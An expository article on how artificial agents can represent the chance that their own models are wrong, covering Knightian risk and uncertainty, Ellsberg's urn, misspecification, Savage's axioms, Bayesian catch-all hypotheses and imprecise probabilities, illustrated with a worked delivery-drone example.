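# How artificial agents represent the possibility that their own models are wrong

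## Risk, ambiguity and a model that may be wrong

An artificial agent is a program that chooses among actions, typically by predicting what each one would lead to and taking the one with the best prospects. Its predictions come from a model, a description of how likely each outcome is given each action. A chess program can have an exact model of the board, because the rules determine which position follows from each move. A delivery drone or a share-trading program has to use an approximate model, which may be poor in ways that neither the agent nor its designers have detected. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied how a decision-maker should represent that possibility and act on it, but they have mostly worked separately, so the same condition goes by several names. The oldest distinction still in common use, between risk and uncertainty, comes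 from Frank Knight's 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*.

### Knight and Ellsberg

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) tried to explain why competition does not drive every firm's profit to zero. A firm that cannot predict individual losses but knows the odds of each kind can spread its losses over many ventures and count them as a cost, like rent. Knight concluded that profit must depend on hazards whose odds nobody knows. He called hazards that people can measure *risk* and those they cannot *uncertainty*.

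Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty by where a probability comes from. The probabilities for a fair die can be worked out from its six faces, and an insurer can find the probability of a fire by counting fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there is no large group of similar decisions to count, and has to rely on an estimate. Knight added that the manufacturer also judges how far to trust the estimate, and that the decision depends as much on this trust as on how favourable the estimate is. An agent that doubts its own model is in a position close to the manufacturer's. Yet Knight thought the distinction makes no practical difference in an isolated decision. In his view, someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as though the two colours were equally likely.

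Forty years later, Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people do not choose that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents the best-known case, which uses an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one marble at random, and there are four possible bets, each paying 1 or nothing.

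| Bet | Pays 1 if the marble is | Winning marbles out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | blue | unknown, from 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | unknown, from 30 to 90 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 60 |

Offered I or II, many people take I. Offered III or IV, many of the same people take IV. Each time they choose the bet whose odds they know: 30 in 90 for bet I and 60 in 90 for bet IV. Now suppose that such a person has probabilities *r*, *b* and *y* for the three colours and always takes the bet with the higher expected payoff. Then:

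- preferring I to II requires *r* > *b*;
- preferring IV to III requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*.

No numbers satisfy both lines. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms for rational preference that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. Formenti (2026) explains in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that, under this principle, a payoff two bets share should not influence the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, while III and IV both pay 1. That is the only difference between the pairs, so it should not reverse anyone's preference.

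Ellsberg did not regard the pattern as a mistake. People who choose this way do so deliberately and consistently, acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a rival reading to Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. On their account, a stranger who offers a bet in ordinary life may well have rigged the odds, and people carry that suspicion over to the urn. A player with a single probability distribution and this suspicion can make Ellsberg's choices without inconsistency, so the urn does not prove that a rational agent needs more than one distribution. It does show that a single distribution over the three colours leaves out whether people know the odds or have made them up, a difference that many people act on.

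### Three layers of uncertainty, and what lies outside them

In Ellsberg's urn, the number of blue marbles is unknown but lies between 0 and 60, so the true mixture must be one of 61 possibilities. Outside the laboratory, an agent rarely has a guarantee that the truth is among the possibilities it considers. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci therefore divided uncertainty into three layers, and later work has largely kept their scheme. *Risk* is uncertainty about the outcome when the agent knows the probabilities. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which of several listed models is right. *Misspecification* means that none of the listed models is right.

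In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues used decks of cards to test how people respond to risk, ambiguity and misspecification. A player wins money by guessing the colour of a card from a deck of unknown size. In the version with risk alone, the deck is either 25% black or 75% black, with equal chances of each, so the player can work out that black has an overall probability of one half. In the ambiguity version, the experimenters keep the same two possible decks but don't tell the player how likely each one is. In the misspecification version, they tell the player that the deck has at least a one-half probability of being one of those two, but that it may contain some other proportion of black cards, which they do not name. The students who played would give up some money to avoid ambiguity, and more to avoid misspecification.

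The same layers appear when someone consults experts. Suppose three engineers each give a different probability that a building will catch fire. Each probability alone describes a risk. Because the engineers disagree, the owner also faces ambiguity about whom to believe. The third layer is the possibility that all three engineers are wrong.

One difficulty with the third layer is that, taken literally, it is always present, because every model simplifies and so every list of models is misspecified. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) start from this point in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* and quote George Box's warning against being "concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". For a decision-maker, the tigers are the errors whose correction would change which action is best. A second difficulty is what "right" could mean for a probability. Formenti's answer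 does not depend on there being a true probability in the world. An agent that faces only ambiguity is committed to expecting that, with enough of the right evidence, its beliefs would settle on one member of its list. An agent that takes misspecification seriously does not commit to this, though it may keep using the list because it has nothing better.

All three layers assume that the agent can at least name what might happen. A misspecified model may include every outcome but assign the wrong probabilities. Under *unawareness*, some possible outcomes or causes are missing from the agent's description of the world. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* illustrates this with a conservationist considering whether to release a moth to destroy the prickly pear, a cactus that had invaded Australia. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. It never occurs to her that it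 might eat native plants instead and become a pest. The real moth, released in the 1920s, worked as intended, but other predators imported into Australia turned out worse. Their second case is Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904 as an alternative to imported coal. The planners could not have counted coal's effect on the climate as a reason against importing it, because hardly anyone then knew of the effect. Knight also allowed for unawareness, ending a list of the factors in uncertainty with events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgment.

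Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, gives a short proof that an agent could not find out by reflection that something is missing from its description. Let Ω be the set of all possible states of the world, and for any event *E* let *K*(*E*) be the set of states in which the agent knows that *E* has happened. The proof assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, so *K*(*E*) lies inside *E*. It also assumes that the agent draws inferences, so if *E* lies inside *F*, then *K*(*E*) lies inside *K*(*F*). Let *U*, the region beyond the agent's knowledge, be everything in Ω that is outside *K*(Ω).

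1. By the first assumption, *K*(*U*) lies inside *U*.
2. Since *U* is part of Ω, the second assumption puts *K*(*U*) inside *K*(Ω).
3. *U* and *K*(Ω) have no state in common, so *K*(*U*) is empty.

The agent can therefore never know that it is in the region beyond its knowledge. Introspection gives the same result whether or not that region contains anything. Learning helps little, because an agent that discovers a new possibility can conclude that it was missing something before, but still cannot tell whether it is missing anything now.

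The proof is about knowledge, however, and an agent can reasonably suspect something without knowing it. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn to recognise the kinds of situation in which surprises tend to occur, such as the introduction of new technologies, even though they cannot say what the surprise will be. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) accounts for such a suspicion by defining the value of an action as a weighted average of its expected value according to the agent's models and a guess at the value of learning something unforeseeable that would overturn those models. The weight on the guess can differ from action to action. Neither the weight nor the guess can come from the agent's models, since both concern what the models leave out.

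### Deep uncertainty in policy analysis

People who advise governments on long-range plans faced the same problem in practice. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that relate the main forces shaping the future, the probability distributions for the important variables in those models, and how to value the possible outcomes. Their test case was sustainable development over the twenty-first century. RAND still uses this definition. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* gives a similar one that also includes disagreement about the system's boundaries.

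This definition is wider than the economists' layers in two respects. It counts disagreement as well as ignorance, so a committee can be deeply uncertain even when each member is sure of an answer, if those answers conflict. It also includes disputes about values. Neither addition applies to a single agent whose designers have already fixed its goal, and for such an agent "deep uncertainty" is a useful umbrella term for ambiguity, misspecification and unawareness. Economists often call this combination Knightian uncertainty.

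### A drone that doubts its weather models

A small example makes these conditions easier to compare. A delivery drone may fly or wait. If it flies and arrives, it earns 10 points; if it crashes, it loses 100; waiting earns 0. With a crash probability of *p*, the expected value of flying is

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*,

which is above zero as long as *p* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. The drone has two weather models. One gives a crash probability of 2%, which makes flying worth 7.8 points on average, and the other gives 6%, which makes it worth 3.4. But the drone has reason to doubt both, say because engineers fitted them to data from calmer places than today's route.

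The ambiguity in this example does not change the drone's decision. Whatever weights the drone gives its two models, the average crash probability stays between 2% and 6%, and flying is the better choice. Only the possibility that both models are wrong could justify waiting.

The standard way to handle the weights is Bayesian. The agent begins with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives its models before it sees the evidence. When evidence arrives, it multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of that evidence under the model, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the *posterior*. If the drone starts with one half on each model and learns that another drone has crashed on a comparable flight, the posterior is 75% on the 6% model and 25% on the 2% model, because a crash is three times as likely under the first. The average crash probability rises from 4%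 to 5%.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish the upper two layers, ambiguity and misspecification. Ambiguity is doubt about the weights on the models, while misspecification is doubt about the probabilities inside them, which adjusting the weights cannot correct.

Bayesian updating finds the true model only if that model is among those the agent considers. Machine learning theorists call this assumption *realizability*. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, who call it often questionable, trace it in decision theory to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose 1950 framework many later writers followed. Suppose the real crash probability on the route is 15%, and the drone sees records of 100 flights, 15 of which ended in a crash. A person looking at those records would discard both of the drone's models, but the drone only compares the two with each other, and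 its calculation favours the 6% model by more than 400,000 to 1. The drone becomes practically certain of a false crash probability, and expects to gain 3.4 points from flying when it would actually lose 6.5 on average.

The case also shows why the distinction between *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty, common in engineering and machine learning, does not line up with the layers in practice. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. Aydogan and colleagues therefore class risk as aleatoric, and both ambiguity and misspecification as epistemic. But the usual measures of epistemic uncertainty work inside an assumed family of models. They measure how much the predictions of the still-plausible models differ, so they can fall with ambiguity even when every model in the family is wrong. At the start, the drone's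 two crash probabilities have a standard deviation of two percentage points around their average of 4%. After the 100 flights, almost all the weight is on one model, and the standard deviation is below a hundredth of a point. By this measure the drone has almost no epistemic uncertainty left, although its favoured figure is nine points away from the truth.

Aleatoric uncertainty is not much better defined, because what counts as chance depends on what the agent can observe. Knight noted that it would seem possible to predict how a die falls if someone could measure every circumstance of the throw, though he suspected that some of the indeterminacy was real. Similarly, a gust that a drone can't predict with one wind gauge might be predictable with ten. The 6% in the second weather model therefore probably includes some ignorance that the model's builders have counted as chance.

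The drone also can't make itself safe by adding every conceivable model to its list. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, caution that if one allows too many ways for a model to be wrong, there may be little of value left to say about the decision. A drone that treats every crash probability from 0 to 100% as possible has no more reason to trust today's forecast than tomorrow's, and if it always prepares for the worst, it will never take off.

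The drone could represent its doubt as a single crash probability, higher than either model gives, which would make waiting the better choice once it passed 1/11. It could instead use a range of probabilities, with none marked as the best. Some economists and control engineers would leave the two models as they are and express the doubt through a more cautious rule for choosing between flying and waiting. Many machine-learning engineers would train several predictors on the same data and use their disagreement as a sign of doubt. Some researchers think no list of models can be enough, however the agent weighs it or hedges against it, because the drone may crash for a reason nobody thought to include.

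## The view that one probability distribution is enough

A Bayesian would say that probabilities measure degrees of doubt, so the drone should assign a probability to both its weather models being wrong, just as it would to rain. It can then average the value of each action over everything it considers possible and take the action with the highest expected value. The best argument for this procedure starts with choices and derives probabilities from them.

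### Savage's theorem

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, a revised edition of his 1954 book) describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A *state* is a way the world might be, described in every respect that matters to the decision. A *consequence* is something that may happen to the person deciding, and an *act* attaches a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten.

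Savage then lays down seven axioms for preferences among acts. In plain terms, and with some help from Pawitan and Lee's *On rereading Savage* (2021), they are:

1. The agent can rank any two acts, possibly as equal, and its rankings never run in a circle.
2. Consequences that two acts share do not affect the choice between them (the sure-thing principle again).
3. An agent that prefers one consequence to another does so whatever the state of the world.
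4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
5. The agent prefers at least one consequence to another.
6. The states divide so finely that changing an act's consequence within any one piece would not reverse a strict preference.
7. If every consequence of one act is at least as good as a second act taken as a whole, the first act is at least as good as the second.

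An agent that satisfies all seven axioms chooses as though it assigned a single probability to every event and a number, the *utility*, to the worth of every consequence, and always took the act with the highest average utility. Only one set of probabilities fits its choices. The theorem is persuasive because the axioms never mention probability. Someone who accepts them can't treat hard cases as involving a second kind of uncertainty, because the result applies to a horse race as well as to a well-made die.

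The second axiom is the obvious one to dispute, because Ellsberg's choosers break it. Pawitan and Lee recount that Ellsberg counted Savage himself among those dismayed to find that they wanted to break it. Savage used the axioms to check his own decisions, not to predict other people's, so these violations don't refute the axioms as he meant them. The first axiom can also be doubted. Savage considered leaving some pairs of acts unranked to allow for indecision, but guessed that this would lead nowhere. Whether an agent that gives up either axiom must choose inconsistently is a separate dispute.

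Savage answered an objection that bears directly on doubt about models. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, the egg's condition alone does not determine the consequence. Savage replied by using four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and whether a rotten egg spoils the omelet. Doubt about a model is also doubt about what leads to what, so it too can be made part of the state and given a probability.

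### Small worlds

Taken to its logical extreme, the theory would have a person choose one plan for their whole life, covering every possible state of the universe. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People instead simplify the decision to a *small world*, which has few enough states to think through. Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world and believed it might be a matter of judgment and experience.

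Savage ridiculed the demand to plan for everything, but still thought the idealized theory was the right thing to study. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads him more strongly, as ridiculing any use of the theory outside a small world. But Binmore has a good explanation of why the size of the world matters. The axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent with one another, but don't require its probabilities to be accurate. To reach a prior worth having, the agent must imagine each thing it might learn, ask what it would then believe, and adjust its snap judgments until they fit together. It can do this only if it can list in advance what it might learn, and Binmore remarks that nobody thinks Isaac Newton should have explored the possibility that a photon might be in two places at once.

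Savage found a further difficulty. A small world can satisfy all seven axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities, because a prize that looks fixed inside it may vary in value outside it. Suppose a woman thinks rain and sunshine equally likely, and the prize for a correct bet on the weather is an umbrella, worth 3 to her in rain and 1 in sunshine. She will bet as though the probability of rain were

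(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%.

Anyone who treats the umbrella as a fixed prize will find her choices consistent but infer the wrong probability from them. Savage felt that people were unlikely to make this mistake, but he could not state a usable test for it, and called that "ground for caution".

Shafer (1986) argued in *Savage Revisited* that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision at hand with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may be good or poor. It is good for a drone with records of ten thousand flights on the same route, but much weaker for a drone whose data come from somewhere else.

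### A probability for being wrong

If the drone gives equal weight to its 2% and 6% models, the average crash probability is 4%. Flying is then worth 10 − 110 × 0.04 = 5.6 points, so the drone flies. The drone may also be unsure about the weights. If it thinks a 50–50 split and an 80–20 split in favour of the safer model are equally likely to be right, averaging them puts 65% on the safer model and gives a crash probability of 3.4%. Pawitan and Lee report that Savage disliked such priors over priors because he foresaw an endless hierarchy that would be hard to interpret, but hierarchical models are now ordinary Bayesian practice. For a single decision, the extra layers always reduce to one pair of weights on the two models, and the drone flies whatever those weights are.

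To represent misspecification the drone needs a *catch-all*, a further hypothesis that none of the listed models holds. Suppose it assumes that in that case a crash is as likely as not. Flying would then be worth −45 points. If the catch-all has weight *w* and the two models share the rest equally, the value of flying is

5.6(1 − *w*) − 45*w* = 5.6 − 50.6*w*,

which falls below zero once *w* passes about 11%. So a single distribution can make the drone wait because its models may be wrong. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed 50%, however. With a crash probability of 20% under the catch-all, the drone would wait only if the catch-all had more than 32% of the weight. If a crash were certain under the catch-all, a weight of 6% would be enough.

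The catch-all also helps to answer the complaint that a single number hides the difference between odds an agent knows and odds it has made up. Suppose two drones both put the chance of a crash at 8.6%, the first from long experience of the route and the second by giving the catch-all a weight of 10%. Both expect to gain about half a point by flying, so both fly. If the second drone could first run a test that would reveal whether the two weather models hold, it would fly if they did and wait if they didn't. This would raise its expected gain to 0.9 × 5.6, or about 5 points, so it should be willing to give up as much as 4.5 points for the test. The first drone should give up nothing for the same test. The drones agree on the chance of a crash, but they value the test differently because the distributions behind that number differ.

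### How much caution a Bayesian can show

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares developed this defence in a series of blog posts against treating Knightian uncertainty as a special kind of uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty*, he argues against the *maxmin rule*, which tells an agent to calculate the expected value of each action under every probability distribution it considers possible, and to choose the action whose lowest expected value is highest. Soares accepts most of the advice that comes with the rule, including that people should expect surprises, widen their error bars, put off decisions while they gather information, and play defensively against an opponent. But he argues that a Bayesian can already do all of this.

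A Bayesian can turn down two bets separately but accept them together, which looks like refusing to commit to a probability. In one of Soares's examples, a coin has already landed. The first bet costs $1,000,000 and pays $2,000,001 if the coin came up heads, and the second has the same terms for tails. At even odds, each bet alone has a slightly positive expected payoff, but losing a million dollars would hurt most people far more than winning a million would help them. Together, the bets guarantee a profit of one dollar. Someone who refuses each bet alone but accepts the pair is still maximizing expected utility, because their caution comes from how they value money.

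A higher penalty makes the drone more cautious about crashing, but not about its own ignorance. If it counted a crash as a loss of more than 240 points instead of 100, it would wait at a crash probability of 4%, even on a route where thousands of flights had established that figure. The value of money can't explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn either, because every bet pays either 1 or nothing, so the bets can differ only in their chance of winning. To reproduce those choices, Soares has to invent two odd Bayesians. One, Paranoid Perry, is certain that nature will resolve any ambiguity against him after he has chosen. The other, Cautious Caul, thinks that every possibility he is unsure about really exists somewhere, and cares only about the version of himself with the worst odds. Both choose as the maxmin rule would, and Soares takes their strangeness as evidence that the rule itself is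 strange.

He argues directly against the rule with two examples. In the Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (average gain $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (average gain $5) | gain $10 |

The lowest average is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the maxmin rule picks A and the player loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred. The rule protects the player only against not knowing which box it is, so it is not a cautious rule in general. The example is a weaker objection to maxmin as a response to ignorance alone, since a maxmin player could also build a dislike of large losses into the payoffs, and would then open drawer B.

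The other example is a bet on a tennis match that is already over. The player has a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won, but hasn't worked out whether it is true, and so concludes that the right probability that she won is either 0 or 1. A bookmaker offers odds of a billion to one on whichever competitor the player prefers. Under the maxmin rule the player refuses, because the worst case for either choice is a certain loss. A Bayesian who gives each competitor a 50% chance accepts. A defender of maxmin can reply that the player should choose the competitor by tossing a fair coin, which gives an even chance of winning the bet whoever won the match. It is still awkward that a player following the rule needs a coin to accept such a good bet.

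Soares's position rests on the idea that risk and uncertainty are ends of one spectrum, as the essay *Risk and uncertainty* argues. Nobody knows a probability with complete certainty, since even a die may have worn unevenly or been swapped. But people are never completely ignorant either. They can say with confidence that a virus that does not yet exist is more likely to kill fewer than a million people than more than a trillion, which exceeds the number of people alive. Most cases lie somewhere between. The essay draws on the philosopher Dominic Roser, who compares someone who ignores weak probabilities to a pilot with poor eyesight who closes her eyes. Roser also points out that planning for the worst case is hopeless if the worst case includes human extinction under every policy. Defenders of worst-case planning therefore restrict it to "realistic" outcomes, but calling an outcome realistic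 is a judgment of probability.

The argument works against a sharp division between known and unknown probabilities, but it does not show that every point on the spectrum is a single number. Poor information might instead support a wide range of probabilities that narrows as the information improves, and an agent that uses such a range is not ignoring what it knows. The essay also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose best forecasters can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty about supposedly unique events, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. This is good evidence that people can make meaningful estimates for unusual questions, although the forecasters were given the possible outcomes and did not have to identify them.

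Soares argues that forecasters can account for outcomes nobody has named. Someone estimating the chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease within 70 years can ask whether the average unforeseen event would help or hinder, and adjust the estimate to match. If there is no reason to expect either, the forecaster leaves the estimate unchanged but expects it to change considerably later. *Risk and uncertainty* calls this approach fairly sound, though with less confidence than it has in the rest, and accepts that people may be unable to give a probability to something they have not thought of.

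### What "something else" predicts

Savage faced the same difficulty at a seminar in London, whose discussion appeared as Savage, Bartlett and colleagues' *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). The statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only over a complete list of possibilities, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of any particular observation given "something else" is likely to be especially vague, which he called "an unpleasant reality". Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads, given "something else". Bayes's rule needs this number because it multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis.

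The drone example shows how much the answer matters. In one version of the drone's catch-all, the crash probability is exactly 50%. In the other, it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%, so it also averages 50%. The catch-all has a weight of 10% in both cases, and the two weather models split the rest equally. The drone then sees the records of 100 flights with 15 crashes.

| | Catch-all fixed at 50% | Catch-all spread from 0 to 100% |
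|---|---|---|
| Overall crash probability before the records | 8.6% (fly) | 8.6% (fly) |
| Weight on the catch-all after the records | below one in ten billion | 78% |
| Overall crash probability after the records | 6.0% (fly) | 13.6% (wait) |

The first flight does not distinguish the two versions, but 15 crashes in 100 flights all but eliminate the fixed version and make the other the leading hypothesis. The fixed version fails because 15% is even further from 50% than from 6%, so the drone ends up more confident in a bad model than it was before. A designer who included the fixed version to represent "my models may be wrong" would only have added a third wrong model.

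The spread-out version does better, but it doesn't cover all of "something else" either, because it assumes that every flight has the same chance of crashing, independently of the others. If crashes come in clusters, say because an icy front brings down every drone in the area at once, the true model lies outside this catch-all too. A wider catch-all could include clusters, but every extension leaves out some models, and Barnard's question still applies to those.

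Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian at the seminar, thought the whole matter was a distraction. He said that a posterior gives the probabilities of the listed hypotheses assuming there is nothing new, and that if someone proposes a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, it can be added. He was willing to leave a small probability ε for hypotheses not on the list. Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to one, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance". Scientists often read probabilities as Lindley did. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) describes it as well known in those fields that most statistical claims need to be taken in context.

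Lindley's position is reasonable for reporting the results of an experiment, but less useful for deciding how to act. Jack Good suggested at the seminar that one could make a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition turns out to be false. A drone can't do the same, because it can't undo a flight if its models turn out to be wrong. To decide, it needs both the weight of the catch-all and what the catch-all predicts, and Lindley's reading leaves out both. Savage himself said the method is workable provided one can tell oneself in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable, and the drone in the example has reason to think it is not.

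### Checking the model from outside

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who both use Bayesian methods, gave a different reply in their 2013 paper *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics*. In their view, a working statistician usually knows that every model on the list is false, and so treats the prior as one more assumption to test rather than requiring it to cover the truth. The statistician fits a model by Bayes's rule, uses it to simulate new data, and compares the simulations with the real data. If they differ in ways that matter, the statistician changes the model.

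The check is easy to carry out for the drone. After the 100 flights, its two original models leave it almost certain that the crash probability is 6%. In simulated batches of 100 flights at that rate, fewer than one batch in a thousand has 15 or more crashes. This casts serious doubt on the model, and the check doesn't require specifying what "something else" predicts. Barnard defended tests of this kind in 1962 as a way to see whether alternatives are needed before constructing them.

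Others at the seminar pointed out that such a check depends on assumptions. Egon Pearson observed that the alternatives a scientist has vaguely in mind affect which test he uses. A drone that counts crashes will detect a wrong crash rate but not clusters of crashes, unless someone thought to look at their timing. A possibility left out of the list of models may therefore be left out of the list of checks too.

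Gelman and Shalizi's reply concedes that an agent needs more than Bayes's rule. The rule moves probability among the hypotheses an agent already has, but it does not include the comparison that leads to abandoning them all. Savage's theorem does not supply that comparison either, since it begins after someone has drawn up the states. In statistical practice, a person makes the comparison, judges how bad a misfit is tolerable, and thinks of a new model. An agent acting alone would need another procedure for each step. It would also need a way to act in the meantime. When the check fails, the drone learns that 6% is wrong but has no better figure to use for the next flight.

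## The view that beliefs should be sets of probabilities

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley hold that an agent's beliefs should be no more exact than its evidence. On their view, once the drone knows that 6% is wrong, it should not simply adopt another figure. Suppose the evidence rules out crash probabilities below 2% and above 15% but gives no reason to prefer any figure in between. The drone should then believe only that the probability lies in that range, and treat no figure within it as its best estimate. This approach is usually called *imprecise probability*. Its defenders still use Bayes's rule, but they apply it to many distributions at once.

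### Evidence that does not fix a number

*Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, by Elga, argues against representing beliefs as sets of probabilities, but quotes defenders of the view. Joyce calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and Levi thought that on some evidence a definite number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, because nothing about the bag suggests a number in the way that an untried coin's symmetry suggests 50%.

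The argument depends on separating three features of evidence. Its *balance* is how far it favours one answer over another, its *weight* is how much of it there is, and its *specificity* is how narrowly it picks out an answer. The evidence is evenly balanced both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin that nobody has tossed, but it has far more weight for the first coin. A report that a coin's chance of heads is 2/3 is more specific than a report that the chance lies between 2/3 and 1, however reliable the source of either. A Bayesian may well give heads a probability of 50% for both the tested and the untested coin, whereas Joyce would give 50% for the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the untested one.

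A Bayesian can reply that the coins differ in how their estimates respond to evidence, since one more toss would hardly change the tested coin's estimate but would change the untested one's a good deal. The two drones that both put the chance of a crash at 8.6% differed in the same way. The encyclopedia accepts this reply but points out that it can't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, since a single bet has the same expected value on either. This objection has no force against a Bayesian who thinks that preference is a mistake.

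The width of a range of probabilities does not measure the weight of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range may be wide even when there is plenty of evidence. Learning something can even widen a range, an effect called dilation.

Another argument, which the encyclopedia credits to Jacob Chandler, is that spreading belief evenly to express ignorance can give conflicting probabilities. Suppose the drone knows only that a 10-kilometre trip will take between 10 and 20 minutes. If it spreads its belief evenly over the time, the chance of a trip longer than 15 minutes is 50%. But it could equally well spread its belief evenly over the average speed, which is between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour. The trip takes longer than 15 minutes if the speed is below 40, which then has a 33% chance. The set of all distributions avoids the conflict because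 it is the same set whether the drone starts from time or speed. The philosopher Jon Williamson, who defends single probabilities, answers that choosing to describe a problem in terms of time or speed already reflects some evidence. But it is hard to see what that evidence would be for a drone that knows only the two limits.

The two camps also disagree about what an ideal agent would be like. Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise probability, and that people may fall short of it because they can't do the necessary computation. Mark Kaplan thinks precision is often the wrong ideal. On Schoenfield's account, a faster computer would bring the drone closer to a single probability, but on Kaplan's it wouldn't, because the drone lacks flight records, not computing power.

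### No preference and indifference

An agent is *indifferent* between two options if it judges them equally good. It may also lack a preference because it cannot compare them. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Suppose waiting becomes worth one point more. If the drone was indifferent between flying and waiting, it will now prefer to wait. If it knows only that the crash probability lies between 2% and 15%, it still has no preference, because flying could be worth anything from −6.5 to 7.8 points.

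Allowing an agent to leave two acts unranked contradicts Savage's first axiom, which requires it to rank any two acts. Critics say that an agent must eventually act, and that its choice shows which option it prefers. The standard answer is that adding a bonus to one option breaks a tie but need not settle a comparison the agent can't make. Kaplan goes further and holds that an agent must sometimes leave two acts unranked, because forcing a ranking doesn't give its evidence its due.

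Savage's method can still be used without the axiom. When some of an agent's rankings are missing, we can consider every way of filling the gaps that satisfies all the axioms. A theorem like Savage's then gives one probability distribution for each completed ranking. Kaplan treats the set of these distributions as a representation of what the agent believes.

### The credal set

Levi called such a collection a *credal set*, which most authors now define as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A set is *closed* if it includes its boundary, which ensures that smallest and largest values exist, and *convex* if it includes every weighted average of its members. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. An action's *lower expectation* and *upper expectation* are its smallest and largest expected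 values over the set.

For the drone, the lower probability of a crash is 2% and the upper probability is 15%. The lower probability of a safe arrival is therefore 85% and the upper probability is 98%. The lower expectation of flying is 10 − 110 × 0.15 = −6.5, and the upper expectation is 10 − 110 × 0.02 = 7.8. Waiting is worth 0 under every member of the set.

Walley interpreted lower and upper expectations as buying and selling prices. Suppose a ticket pays 100 points if the drone crashes, and the drone gives it a lower expectation of 2 and an upper expectation of 15. The drone would buy the ticket for less than 2 points and sell it for more than 15, but may refuse to do either at prices in between. A Bayesian who puts the crash probability at 6% values the ticket at 6 points, and so finds at least one side of the trade acceptable at any price. Walley's supporters therefore say that only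 an agent with a set of probabilities can fully suspend judgment.

In Ellsberg's urn, red has probability 1/3, while blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. These separate ranges leave out the fact that every distribution in the set gives blue and yellow a combined probability of exactly 2/3. The lower expectations of the four bets are 1/3 on red, 0 on blue, 1/3 on red or yellow, and 2/3 on blue or yellow. Someone who ranks the bets by these numbers makes the choices that no single distribution could explain.

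A credal set can also result from exact information. Suppose the drone has exact probabilities for ice (6%) and a motor fault (4%), either of which would bring it down, but doesn't have any information about whether the two tend to occur together. The chance of at least one is 6% if motor faults occur only when there is ice, and 10% if the two never coincide. Flying is then worth between −1 and 3.4 points, so the two exact probabilities don't settle whether the drone should fly.

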